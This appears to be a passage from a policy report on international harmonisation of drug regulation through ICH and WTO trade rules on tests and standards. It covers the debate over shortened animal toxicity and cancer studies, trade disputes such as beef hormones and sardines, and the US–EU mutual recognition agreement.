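"Safety" here means laboratory and animal tests. The efficacy guidelines cover studies in people, including the side effects observed in them. The multidisciplinary family includes MedDRA, a dictionary of medical terms for reporting side effects. Without it, one company might record a "heart attack" and another a "myocardial infarction", and a regulator searching for one term would miss the other.

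The best-known efficacy guideline is E6, Good Clinical Practice. It does for trials in people roughly what Good Laboratory Practice does for animal studies, and it protects the participants as well as the data. An ethics committee must approve the trial before it starts. Participants must give informed consent, the doctors must follow a written protocol, and the company that pays for the trial must monitor how they run it and how they keep records. A regulator can then use a trial from another country with some assurance that the patients existed, agreed to take part and received the reported treatment.

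ICH adopted the first version of its good clinical practice guideline, E6, in 1996. Many companies responded by sending monitors to check nearly every entry in the trial data against hospital records, which was expensive and did not always catch the errors that mattered. In the third revision, adopted in January 2025, ICH instead asks companies to identify in advance the errors that could harm participants or distort the result, and to concentrate their checks on those.

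The revision consists of general principles and annexes for different kinds of trial, according to the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2025). This layout should let ICH add a new type of trial without reopening the whole guideline. The principles and first annex took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025 (The Front Room, *ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice*). The second annex covers trials that participants join partly from home, trials run within ordinary medical care, and the use of data such as existing health records. ICH adopted it on 3 June 2026, and it takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027 (*EMA publishes Consolidated ICH E6(R3) Guideline*).

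### The 2015 reform

For its first 25 years, ICH was a conference without legal status, and three rich regions controlled it. Other regulators used its guidelines but could not join its working groups as experts until 2011. Canada and Switzerland joined the steering committee only in 2014.

On 23 October 2015 ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law. The Assembly took over the main decisions, including adopting guidelines and admitting members. A smaller management committee handles finances and oversees the working groups. Membership opened to regulators everywhere and to more industry associations, including those of generic drug makers.

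ICH had eight members and two observers in 2015. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). Nigeria and South Africa joined in November 2025, according to South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA. China is also a member, although it remains outside the OECD's system for accepting chemical test data.

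As evidence of commitment, a regulator applying to join ICH should already have implemented three "Tier 1" guidelines, on stability, the manufacture of active ingredients and Good Clinical Practice. After joining, it submits a plan to implement five "Tier 2" guidelines within five years. These cover reports of side effects, MedDRA and the common application format. Members should adopt the remaining "Tier 3" guidelines as soon as possible.

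ICH relies mainly on questionnaires to check whether regulators follow its guidelines, whereas the OECD sends foreign inspectors to evaluate each country's laboratory inspectorate. The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, which belongs to the data company Clarivate, surveyed regulators and drug companies in 2019, 2021 and 2024. It asked whether a regulator had published a given guideline, whether it had added or removed requirements without good reason, and whether its staff followed the guideline in practice.

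The 2024 survey covered 64 guidelines, according to Citeline's *ICH Guidelines*. GMP Publishing's *ICH* reports that all 19 regulators approached replied, as did 26 companies, or 70% of those asked. Eglovitch's *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (2024) reports that implementation of Tier 2 guidelines rose from 47% in 2019 to 64% in 2021 and 73% in 2024, and implementation of Tier 3 guidelines rose from 70% in 2021 to 79% in 2024. The Tier 3 figure rose largely because Brazil, China and Turkey had caught up.

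These percentages are probably somewhat too favorable to the regulators. They start from the regulators' own declarations, and ICH uses the results to decide who may stand for election to its management committee. The companies' answers, which serve as a check, mostly matched those declarations, but a company may hesitate to criticize an agency that will judge its next drug. Membership also changed between surveys. The United Kingdom, for instance, which had long applied ICH guidelines as part of the EU, was an observer in 2021 and a member by 2024.

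According to RAPS, the 2021 survey found that regulators fell short because they lacked staff, had conflicting local rules or did not fully understand the guideline. The 2019 survey found that observers altered guidelines more often than members did, and that founding and permanent members altered them least. Every regulator that had made changes considered them justified.

### The Common Technical Document

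Even when regulators accepted the same studies, they wanted them arranged differently in the dossier, the set of data and summaries that a company submits to a regulator. In the 1990s, a company with a finished American dossier had to rearrange it, rewrite the summaries and renumber the contents before it could apply in Europe or Japan, even though this work produced no new knowledge about the drug.

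In 2000 ICH agreed on a single arrangement, the Common Technical Document (CTD), which has five modules:

| Module | Contents | What changes for another region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forms, proposed label and other regional documents | Nearly everything |
| 2 | Summaries of Modules 3 to 5 | Some emphasis, and in Japan the language |
| 3 | Quality: ingredients, manufacture, stability | Some local requirements |
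| 4 | Reports of laboratory and animal studies | Very little |
| 5 | Reports of clinical studies | Sometimes extra analyses |

Each region decides what goes in Module 1, so it is not strictly part of the common document. Leaving this module to the regions was sensible, because labels, patents and legal declarations depend on national law, and trying to harmonize them could have delayed agreement on the science.

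Module 2 condenses the evidence in stages. Module 5 may contain thousands of pages on a single trial. The clinical summary in Module 2 brings all the trials together in roughly 50 to 400 pages, not counting tables. In the clinical overview, of about 30 pages, the company argues that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It must include references so that an assessor who doubts a sentence in the overview can trace it to the summary, then to the trial report, and finally to the table with the original result. A common format for reporting tests of AI models could let outsiders check developers' claims in the same way.

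The electronic version, the eCTD, dates from 2003. An index file records where each document belongs and whether it is new or replaces an earlier one. When a company sends six more months of stability data, the assessor sees the updated table in its usual place and can still open the old one. The FDA began accepting a newer version, eCTD 4.0, in September 2024.

ICH is now revising the quality part of the CTD. The May 2025 draft reworks Modules 2 and 3 to cover both a drug's first approval and its whole life on the market, including later changes in manufacture (*ICH M4Q Guideline Updated*). Module 2 would contain the main information assessors use in their review, and Module 3 would hold the supporting detail. The public comments filled 145 pages when the EMA published them in February 2026 (*ICH M4Q(R2): List of comments published*). The revision was still in development that June (Eglovitch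 2026, *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*). Changing the format is hard because hundreds of companies have built it into their software, even if most of them want a better one.

### One tablet in three regions

Suppose a company has developed a new tablet for high blood pressure, applied to the FDA, and now wants approval in the EU and Japan.

A company can reuse the animal studies in Module 4 almost unchanged. It can also reuse the clinical trial reports in Module 5, including those from hospitals outside the region. The FDA usually also expects analyses that combine the results of all the trials, along with data on each patient. A company that has prepared these for the United States can use them elsewhere.

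Most of Module 3 carries over too. The chemistry of the tablet is the same everywhere, and one stability study can serve all three regions. But the company may have to add batch records for the American application or show that an ingredient meets the Japanese pharmacopoeia. Regulators also want to know that the factory is sound, and can avoid a second inspection only where they have agreed to rely on each other's inspections.

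Module 1 needs the most new writing. For the FDA, the company has supplied American prescribing information, patent details and a statement of the investigators' financial interests. The EU requires its own form of product information, a patient leaflet, a plan for managing the drug's risks and an assessment of what happens when the drug reaches rivers and soil. Japan requires its own forms and package insert in Japanese, along with a Japanese version of the Module 2 summaries.

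The regulators may also ask different questions about the same evidence. If the trials included few Japanese patients, Japan's agency may ask whether the dose is right for them. ICH tried to reduce this problem in 2017 with E17, a guideline on planning trials across several regions from the start. The company still has to answer each agency separately, and an answer that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

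### How often the FDA and the EMA agree

*A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2020), written by staff of the two agencies, compares their decisions on 107 applications for new medicines. The agencies agreed on whether to approve the drug in 91% of first decisions. Including later rounds, in which an agency reconsidered a drug it had first turned down, raised agreement to 98%. The agencies initially disagreed on about ten drugs and still disagreed on two after those rounds.

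The most common reason for disagreement was that the agencies drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked, sometimes from the same data. The second most common was that they had received different data. Companies often applied to the FDA first, so the EMA sometimes saw an additional trial or, especially for cancer drugs, longer follow-up of the same patients. Dossiers in the same format can therefore contain different data if the company submits them at different times.

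The high agreement rate could arise largely by chance, because both agencies approve most of the applications they receive. If each approved 95% of them at random, they would agree about 90% of the time. The sample also leaves out drugs that a company submitted to only one agency, perhaps because it expected the other to refuse. The agencies may also approve the same drug for different patients. The study cannot show how much of the agreement is due to ICH, because there is no comparable figure from before 1990.

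The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how far regulators can diverge on largely the same evidence. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both early because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found that patients on the high dose declined somewhat more slowly in one trial, but not in the other. The drug clearly reduced amyloid plaques in both trials. These are protein deposits in the brain that many researchers suspect cause the disease.

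In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab through a procedure that accepts an indirect sign of benefit if it is reasonably likely to predict a real one. The agency counted the reduction in plaques as such a sign. In December the EMA's committee recommended refusal. It found that nobody had established that removing plaques helped patients, that the two trials conflicted, and that some patients' brain scans showed swelling or bleeding. The same month, a Japanese expert committee postponed its decision and asked for more data.

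Regulators in ICH's three founding regions thus reached three different decisions on the same drug. They disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept before letting patients take it, so a better dossier would not have led them to the same decision.

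## Did pharmaceutical harmonization lower safety standards?

Drug companies helped write ICH's rules for testing their own products, and several of those rules shortened tests or reduced their number. The sociologist John Abraham has argued, with Tim Reed and later Rachel Ballinger, that these changes made patients less safe. In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, Abraham and Reed accuse regulators and companies of using talk of scientific progress to justify the "lowering and loosening" of animal testing.

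The dispute often mixes the questions of who decides which tests a drug must pass, whether the requirements were weakened, and whether patients were harmed. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, companies can help write a sound rule, and regulators can drop a useful test without industry involvement.

### Who decides

In ICH's early years, the drug companies' international federation housed and funded it. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (Wiktorowicz, Moscou and Lexchin, 2018) reports that company representatives could chair the groups that wrote guidelines, and that industry had as many votes as the regulators. Patient groups could only comment on drafts. Berman (2011) reports in *The Public-Private Nature of Harmonization Networks* that the usual explanation was that they lacked the scientific expertise. Berman also points out that companies had more power in ICH than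 under American or European rules, which let their employees advise a regulator but not share in its decisions.

Abraham and Ballinger (2012), in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, describe the result as regulatory capture, in which an agency shifts from its duty to the public toward the commercial interests of the industry it oversees. *The globalisation of regulatory requirements*, a DND Working Group paper published by Médecins Sans Frontières, calls the trend "creeping privatization".

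Regulators had practical reasons for including companies in ICH. About 95% of drug development takes place inside companies, which often keep their findings secret, so regulators depended on them to learn about new science. The European Commission had already worked with industry while harmonizing rules among its own member states. The FDA was more reluctant, but it was short of money and under political pressure to approve drugs faster. People involved in ICH told Berman that the company scientists cared more about their standing among other scientists than about commercial matters. This claim comes from insiders, but it is somewhat plausible because a scientist who defends a bad guideline in public risks some embarrassment.

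Nobody disputes that companies had seats in the harmonization process. This gave them the opportunity to weaken the rules, but it does not prove that they did so, and Berman found it "difficult to judge" whether the guidelines favored commercial interests.

ICH has since reduced industry's formal power. Company representatives stopped chairing the working groups between 2010 and 2012. Reforms completed in 2015 gave regulators the final say and replaced industry funding with membership fees. But companies still help draft the guidelines, and the reforms did not give patients a seat.

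### Shorter toxicity studies

In a chronic toxicity study, researchers give animals a drug for months to find damage that a shorter study would miss. Companies normally test one rodent species, usually the rat, and one other species, such as the dog. Wiktorowicz and colleagues list how long each region required these studies to last.

| Region | Before ICH | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 6 months | 6 months |
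| Japan | 12 months | 6 months |
| Canada | 18 months | 6 months |
| United States | 12 months | 9 months |

These figures do not separate rodents from other animals. The ICH guideline sets six months for rodents and nine for other species, so Japan's later figure probably applies only to rodents. Wiktorowicz and colleagues also date the American change to 2013, but the FDA's *Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1999) put it into effect in June 1999.

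Even with these corrections, no region in the table required a longer study than before. The regions also did not fully converge, because the EU still accepted six-month studies in non-rodents, according to the EMA's *ICH Topic S 4 Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1999). A company that sold a drug only in Europe could therefore end its study three months earlier than the common guideline suggested.

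The regulators picked 16 cases and together compared the results at six and 12 months in detail. In some cases, the extra six months revealed nothing new. In others, the regulators could not agree on whether the two studies were similar enough to compare. In "a number of cases", which the guideline does not specify, harm appeared by 12 months that had not appeared by six. The regulators concluded that a nine-month study would or could have detected this harm, but they did not agree on whether it mattered for patients.

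This is weak support for nine months, because "could have detected" is a tentative claim and the guideline cites no nine-month studies of the same drugs. The stated aim of avoiding duplicate tests does not justify choosing nine months over 12 either. Companies had been running partly overlapping six- and 12-month studies for different regulators, and a common 12-month rule would also have ended that duplication. But it would have lengthened the studies required in Europe, where regulators evidently thought longer studies were unnecessary.

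The FDA left some room for longer studies, noting that 12 months might be more appropriate for a drug that acts on a new target in the body, or for a drug for long-term use that was approved after only short trials, such as some AIDS treatments. It published the draft for comment in November 1997 and received no comments. That could mean that outsiders agreed with the change, or that few people outside the industry pay attention to how long dog studies last.

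The World Health Organization made the opposite complaint about some other ICH rules. It argued that they relied on expensive technology that had no demonstrated safety benefits and that small manufacturers in poorer countries struggled to afford. Both criticisms can be true, because a large research company gains both from fewer tests on its new drugs and from technical standards that its smaller competitors cannot meet.

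### Replacing the second cancer study

Abraham's argument is more persuasive for cancer tests. By the late 1970s, regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan all expected companies to test whether drugs caused cancer in two species, usually rats and mice, over most of the animals' lifespan. Abraham and Ballinger therefore argue that ICH had nothing to harmonize and lowered a standard the regions already shared.

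They are right about the number of species, but the regions differed on which drugs needed the tests. The FDA required them for drugs patients would take for more than three months, while Europe and Japan required them only beyond six months. ICH chose six months, again the less demanding option.

Supporters of change argued that the old studies used many animals and revealed little about the risks to people. *Evaluation of the carcinogenic potential of pharmaceuticals* (Monro and MacDonald, 1998) estimated that testing each drug took more than 1,200 animals and at least three years, and described the results as an unreliable guide to human risk. Industry and European regulators proposed dropping the mouse study altogether. The FDA refused because it believed that drugs that cause tumors in more than one species posed the greatest threat to people.

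The 1997 compromise kept the two-year rat study but allowed the six-month test in genetically modified mice to replace the mouse study. Scientists either add a cancer gene to these mice or remove a gene that suppresses tumors, such as p53. A drug that causes cancer should then produce tumors much sooner than in ordinary mice.

ICH adopted this option before anyone had validated the new mice for the purpose. Industry then ran the validation, a $35 million program in 55 laboratories. Thirty companies provided the core funding, and all nine members of the steering committee came from industry. The program tested 21 compounds, only six of which were known to cause cancer in people.

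The mouse tests were good at clearing compounds that don't cause cancer in people but poor at detecting those that do. Of 32 tests on the six human carcinogens, 17 (53%) were correctly positive, nine were negative and six were unclear. The tests correctly cleared 82% of the compounds that cause cancer in rodents but not in people, and all of those that cause it in neither.

Abraham and Ballinger see the choice of compounds as evidence of bias, because the compounds mainly tested for false alarms, the error companies fear most. A former senior FDA scientist told them that regulators would have chosen differently. False alarms can also hurt patients by keeping a useful drug off the market, but six carcinogens are too few to evaluate a test meant mainly to detect carcinogens.

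The 53% figure also overstates what regulators gave up, because the modified mice were meant to be used alongside the rat study. Researchers at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences found that tests in the modified mice alone missed significantly more known or probable human carcinogens than the two lifespan studies, but did better when combined with a long-term rat study. A British government advisory committee still concluded that none of the modified mice was a suitable replacement for the old mouse study.

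Experience with real drugs added to the doubts. By the mid-2000s, the p53 mouse test had been negative for all five drugs submitted to the EMA with it and for 16 of the 17 submitted to the FDA. Most of those 16 had tested positive both for genetic damage and in the long-term rat study. Regulators responded by asking for 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15, to make tumors easier to detect.

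Abraham and Ballinger, who interviewed 53 regulators, company scientists and other experts, interpret this as regulatory capture followed by a late attempt to rescue the regulators' reputation. Regulators and companies tend to describe it as learning. The larger groups fit either account, and a theory that treats every concession as capture and all resistance as recovery is hard to disprove. But the critics also point out that regulators accepted the mouse tests even though the validation program had already shown that these tests missed known carcinogens, which is hard to explain as learning.

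### Predicting the rat study

ICH tested its next reduction much more carefully. According to ICH's announcement, quoted in *ICH Looking to Establish New Harmonized Guideline on Carcinogenicity Testing* (Gaffney, 2012), the aim was to decide "without compromising safety" when a two-year rodent study was worth running.

Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, who represented companies in the working group, acknowledge in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (2024) that the idea began in industry. Company scientists had looked back at 182 compounds from 13 companies and checked for three warning signs: suspicious tissue changes in shorter rat studies, hormonal effects and genetic damage. When all three were absent, the two-year rat study found no tumors in 82% of cases. The scientists judged the tumors in the other 18% to be of doubtful relevance to people.

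That analysis started from known rat results, whereas ICH's prospective study of 2013–2020 collected predictions before the results were known. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024), whose authors worked for the regulators, describes the procedure. A company with a rat study planned or under way recorded its predictions of what the study would find and whether the result would be useful. It had to do this without using interim results and before the rats had received the drug for 18 months, a limit that ICH later cut to 14 months. Regulators from the EU, Japan and the United States, later joined by Canada and Switzerland, then judged each prediction separately, without knowing the company or the drug.

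Companies submitted 49 predictions. ICH excluded one because it contained interim data, and companies never supplied the rat results for three others. The remaining 45 fell into four categories.

| Expected cancer risk | Companies' count | Regulators' count | Tumors found | No tumors | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely in people | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain, so run the rat study | 11 | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
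| Likely in rats but not in people | 14 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Unlikely in either | 17 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The last three columns show the regulators' reading of the rat results, grouped by the regulators' own categories.

Companies considered the rat study unnecessary for the 31 drugs in the bottom two rows. At least one regulator agreed in 24 of these cases (77%), but all the regulators agreed in only 12. Bourcier and colleagues divide those 12 by the 45 completed cases to estimate that companies could avoid about 27% of two-year rat studies. For the first eight cases, the regulators recorded a single category even if they had not all agreed, so the number of unanimous cases could be slightly lower.

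The results for those 12 drugs matter most because companies would no longer run those studies. Seven of the studies found no tumors, two were unclear and three found tumors. In one of the three, a diabetes drug caused adrenal tumors, as the company had predicted. An insomnia drug caused leukemia and a thyroid cancer that nobody had predicted, but only at more than 60 times the exposure expected in patients.

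The third case is more worrying. Everyone had placed a heart drug in the lowest-risk category, but in the two-year study it caused cancer of the uterus in rats at only about twice the expected human exposure. The earlier six-month study had shown a marked increase in uterine weight, which neither the company nor the regulators recognized as a warning. Bourcier and colleagues now recommend treating such a change as a possible risk factor, which they would not have learned to do without the two-year study.

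One such miss in 12 is too little evidence for a reliable error rate, since by a standard statistical calculation the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 40%. The 27% may also not apply to new drugs in general, because companies chose which drugs to submit and ICH had particularly encouraged them to submit those for which a rat study seemed unnecessary.

The study also provides some evidence against regulatory capture, because regulators who did not know whose drug they were judging were stricter than the companies, even though the proposal had come from industry. They unanimously rejected seven of the companies' 31 requests to treat the rat study as unnecessary. They also classed eight rat results as unclear, seven of which the companies had reported as negative.

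ICH adopted the new approach as an addendum in August 2022. A company can now argue that a rat study would add nothing, based on six kinds of evidence, including how the drug works, its effects on hormones and the immune system, and the tissue changes in shorter studies. Each study avoided spares 500 to 700 rats. The *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity* (van der Laan, 2023) gives animal use and cost as reasons for reviewing the old requirement.

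Under the 1997 compromise and the addendum, some drugs can reach the market without any two-year cancer study in animals. Abraham and Ballinger reported in 2012 that many in industry saw dropping the mouse study as a step toward this. The requirement was loosened further after the 2015 reform gave regulators more control, so industry's formal powers cannot fully explain the change.

### Did patients come to harm?

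The prospective study compared predictions with tumors in rats and followed no patients, so it cannot answer this question. If the rat study is a poor guide to human cancer, as its critics say, a drug could be unsafe for people even if the prediction matched the rat result, or safe even if the prediction missed a rat tumor. The same problem arose when scientists judged new skin allergy tests against an imperfect mouse test.

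Direct evidence of harm would be hard to get. Abraham and Ballinger note that cancers can take decades to develop, longer than a clinical trial can run, and that monitoring after sale would find them too late to prevent them. They do not identify a drug that passed the newer tests and then gave patients cancer, and they conclude only that ICH may have broken its promise not to compromise safety. But the lack of known victims is weak reassurance, because a doctor who diagnoses a common cancer has little reason to suspect a drug the patient took years earlier.

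A change to clinical trials offers better evidence, because the data come from people. Companies had to treat patients for at least 12 months before applying to sell a drug for long-term use, and ICH cut that minimum to six months. Berman cites research, available to regulators at the time, which found that about a quarter of the serious side effects in one-year trials occurred after the sixth month, and about an eighth appeared for the first time then.

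Fernand Sauer, who headed the European Commission's pharmaceuticals unit, responded to Abraham's criticisms by saying that the reductions followed extensive consultation and scientific review, and that Europe and Japan had always considered the lighter requirements adequate. *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (Abraham and Reed, 2003), which deals with cancer tests, counters this kind of argument by suggesting that ICH may be turning past permissive practices into future scientific standards. Long use in Europe would be good evidence for the lighter requirements only if somebody had checked whether European patients suffered more late side effects than American ones. If a trial lasts six months, a reaction that begins in the seventh month will usually be discovered only once the drug is on sale and many more people are taking it.

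## World Trade Organization rules on tests and standards, from 1995

The vehicle, chemical and drug regimes all depend on regulators who want to cooperate, but trade law also applies to those who don't. If a country's test keeps out foreign products, the exporting countries can demand a justification.

The Standards Code of 1979 told governments not to use product standards as trade barriers and to base those standards on international ones where they existed. But only about 30 governments signed it, and a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in January 1995, every member had to accept a revised version of the code, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, and a losing member could no longer block a ruling on its own.

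### What the agreement requires

Suppose a European toy maker objects to Japan's compression test, which uses slightly more force than the EU's. Article 2.2 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than is needed to achieve a legitimate aim, taking into account the harm that failing to achieve it could cause. Protecting children is clearly a legitimate aim, so in practice the EU would have to identify a less restrictive rule that protected Japanese children equally well.

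Article 2.4 adds a duty to use international standards. If a relevant one exists or is nearly finished, Japan must base its regulation on it, unless the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for the purpose, for instance because of the country's climate. Under Article 2.5, a safety, health or environmental rule that follows an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A complainant can try to rebut this, but a government that adopts the shared test is much safer from challenge than one that writes its own.

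The duties to accept other countries' rules and results are weaker. Article 2.7 asks members only to give "positive consideration" to treating a foreign regulation as equivalent, so Japan could consider the European figure and refuse it. Under Article 6, members must accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own. They may first ask for proof that the laboratory is competent, such as accreditation. The importing country therefore judges whether the foreign procedure is good enough, whereas under the OECD's rule for chemicals it must accept any study that meets the agreed conditions.

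Article 5.4 of the agreement also allows countries to depart from international guidance on conformity assessment for reasons that include "infrastructural problems." A country with poor wiring could cite this provision to justify having its own laboratories test imported toasters.

### Hormones in beef

A parallel agreement, on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, covers food safety and animal and plant health, and requires more scientific support. A government must base its measures on a risk assessment. It may set stricter rules than the international standard if it can justify them scientifically. When the evidence is insufficient, it may act provisionally but must keep looking for more.

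The EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones led to a dispute under these rules. The EU had applied the ban to imports since 1989. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, adopted standards that treated five of the six hormones as safe when farmers used them properly. The vote was 33 to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban at the WTO.

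In January 1998 the Appellate Body, which heard appeals in WTO disputes, held that the EU was free to aim for a lower risk than Codex did, but had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The EU's studies addressed whether the hormones could cause cancer in general, but not whether residues in meat from treated cattle could.

The EU lost the case but kept its ban on hormone-treated beef. In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose punitive tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year, and Canada to do the same on a smaller scale. The EU paid for more studies and rewrote the ban in 2003. Under a 2009 settlement with the United States, the EU opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from untreated cattle, and the United States phased out its tariffs. The WTO could therefore make the stricter rule expensive to keep but could not remove it. The EU could easily afford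 the tariffs, but a small country that depends on a few exports might have given in.

### What counts as an international standard

The food agreement names the bodies whose standards count, including Codex, so the Codex standards on hormones counted despite the narrow vote. The agreement on technical barriers names no such bodies. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it agreed on six principles for developing international standards: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and attention to the needs of developing countries.

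Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards organization ASTM, concludes that whether a standard is international depends on the process used to develop it, not the name of the body that issued it. ASTM has an interest in this reading because its members are individuals and companies rather than countries. European governments have tended to favor bodies in which each country has one national member, such as the International Organization for Standardization. The choice matters commercially because companies that already build to a standard gain when other governments must use it.

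Peru's dispute with the EU over sardines depended on whether a standard needs consensus. A 1989 EU regulation reserved the name "sardines" on preserved fish for a single species, common in European waters. A Codex standard also allowed the name for a Pacific species that Peru exports, if the label added a qualifier such as the country or region. Peru filed its complaint in March 2001.

The EU argued that a standard counted only if it had been adopted by consensus. The Appellate Body disagreed, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties. *Trade Description of Sardines*, a summary from the Office of the US Trade Representative, reports that the Appellate Body also held that Article 2.4 covers regulations older than the WTO, so a government cannot ignore a new standard just because its own rule came first. The original panel had required the EU to prove that the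 Codex standard was unsuitable. The Appellate Body helped regulators by instead requiring Peru to prove that the standard was suitable. Peru had done so, and the two sides announced a settlement in July 2003, 28 months after the complaint.

A government can therefore face a legal claim based on a voluntary standard it opposed. This gives governments a reason to fight harder over drafts in bodies like Codex, which probably slows agreement.

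The second dispute, known as *US–Tuna II*, was about who could join the body that set a standard. American rules denied the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught by encircling dolphins with nets, a method common in Mexico's fleet. Mexico wanted the United States to use the definition from a regional dolphin conservation agreement, which allowed the label if an observer confirmed that no dolphin had been killed or seriously injured.

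A panel accepted that definition as an international standard but found it unsuitable for the American objectives. The Appellate Body held that it was not an international standard, because the regional agreement was not open to all WTO members. Countries could join only by invitation, and the existing parties had to agree on each invitation by consensus. The Appellate Body relied on the six principles, which gave a committee's guidance legal weight. The WTO adopted the ruling on 13 June 2012, according to its *Dispute Settlement Reports 2012*. The United States still lost on another ground, because its rules were less strict about dolphins killed by other fishing methods. It tightened those rules and won in 2018.

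Together, the two rulings mean that an international standard must come from a body open to every country but need not have unanimous support. It is unclear whether the OECD's Test Guidelines qualify, because the OECD chooses its members, although non-members can join its system for accepting data. A test for AI models written by an invitation-only group of governments would have the same problem. It is also unclear whether the agreement would apply to such a test, since the agreement covers products, and a model used over the internet may count as a service.

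### Settling complaints without a ruling

Most disagreements never reach a panel. A member planning a regulation that would significantly affect trade and isn't based on an international standard must notify the other members while it can still change the draft, give them time to comment, and take their comments into account. A member that still objects can raise a "trade concern" in committee, where the regulating country has to explain the regulation to the whole membership. This costs far less than a lawsuit, and the officials present often know the product.

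The committee on technical barriers discussed 79 trade concerns at its 100th meeting, on 10–13 November 2026 (WTO, *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting*, 2026). The food committee's count rose from 71 in November 2025 to 76 in March 2026 and 79 in June (Food Safety News, *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting*, 2026). In November it was 78, mostly old complaints (Whitworth, *Countries try to solve food safety trade disputes at WTO meeting*, 2026). Because the totals partly measure how long complaints stay open, they do not show how quickly governments are creating new barriers.

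Data on how often concerns are resolved are harder to find. The Council for Trade in Goods, the parent body of both committees, reviewed 241 concerns that members had raised in the council itself since 1995. Members had reported 35% of them as fully or partly resolved by May 2026, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). That figure may understate the committees' success rate, because the council tends to get the more political disputes and governments have little reason to report a concern once it is resolved. The figure also covers subjects other than tests and standards.

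Committee talks matter more now that litigation has become unreliable. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, and since December 2019 it has lacked the three judges it needs to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the appeal. The EU, China, Japan and several dozen others have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. Peru could still get a binding decision against the EU, but the United States could prevent one against itself by appealing. Governments may therefore feel less pressure to settle in committee too, although most concerns never led to litigation even when the Appellate Body worked.

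### The US–EU agreement of 1998

Article 6.3 encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition of each other's conformity assessments. The United States and the EU signed the most ambitious such agreement of the period in May 1998. Each side kept its own rules but agreed to let the other side's laboratories check exports against them, and to accept the results.

| Sector | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | In operation |
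| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | In operation |
| Recreational boats | In operation |
| Electrical safety | Suspended by the EU |
| Medical devices | Never fully in operation |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Stalled until 2017, complete for human medicines in 2019 |

Recognition worked for telecommunications because the American regulator was already handing routine certification to private laboratories, and it cared little whether a competent laboratory was in the United States or Europe. Recognition failed for electrical safety because the US workplace safety agency insisted on evaluating each laboratory itself and would not rely on a European government's assurance. American companies also had little to gain, because the EU let manufacturers certify the safety of most electrical products themselves, so recognition would not have spared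 them much testing.

Inspections of medicine factories were harder still. The agreement gave the FDA three years to decide whether each EU country's inspectors were equivalent to its own, but the FDA did not finish in time and the plan lapsed. Both sides went on inspecting many of the same factories.

Two legal changes revived the 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU. In 2012 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to rely on foreign inspectors capable of meeting American requirements, and in 2017 the FDA made a confidentiality arrangement that let it share full inspection reports, including trade secrets. From 2014, FDA staff also watched EU countries audit each other's inspectorates, which gave them evidence they could not get from documents. The revised agreement took effect in November 2017 with eight EU countries. The FDA recognized the last of the 28 in July 2019, 21 years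 after the original signing, even though the two regulators had worked together in ICH since 1990. Each can still inspect a factory itself when it sees a reason to.

Trade negotiators had promised recognition before the regulators who had to carry it out were convinced. A narrower 2004 agreement on marine equipment, such as life jackets, went more smoothly because both sides already applied the rules of the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency. Countries have also promised recognition for vehicles in some recent trade deals.

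### Do these rules deter protection?

A training course from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, describes the agreement on technical barriers as a balance between preventing protectionism and preserving each member's right to regulate. Critics think the balance favors trade. A health ministry that fears a lawsuit may soften a rule or never propose it, and poorer countries have the most to fear because they have few trade lawyers. This effect is hard to measure because rules that were never proposed leave no record.

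Cigarette packaging is a rare visible case of WTO law helping to delay a national rule. Several countries challenged Australia's 2012 plain-packaging requirement at the WTO. New Zealand's government wanted a similar law but decided in 2013 to wait for the outcome, and plain packs did not reach its shops until 2018. WTO law was only partly responsible for the delay, because a tobacco company was also suing Australia under an investment treaty. Australia won at the WTO in 2018 and again on appeal in 2020.

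Defenders of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade can point to its text, which recognizes each country's right to protect health and the environment "at the levels it considers appropriate", and to the rulings under it. The Appellate Body never upheld a finding that a regulation was stricter than necessary under Article 2.2, and it overturned such findings against American labeling rules for tuna and meat. Governments that lost cases about technical regulations usually lost because they had treated foreign products worse than domestic ones, and they could correct this without lowering the level of protection.

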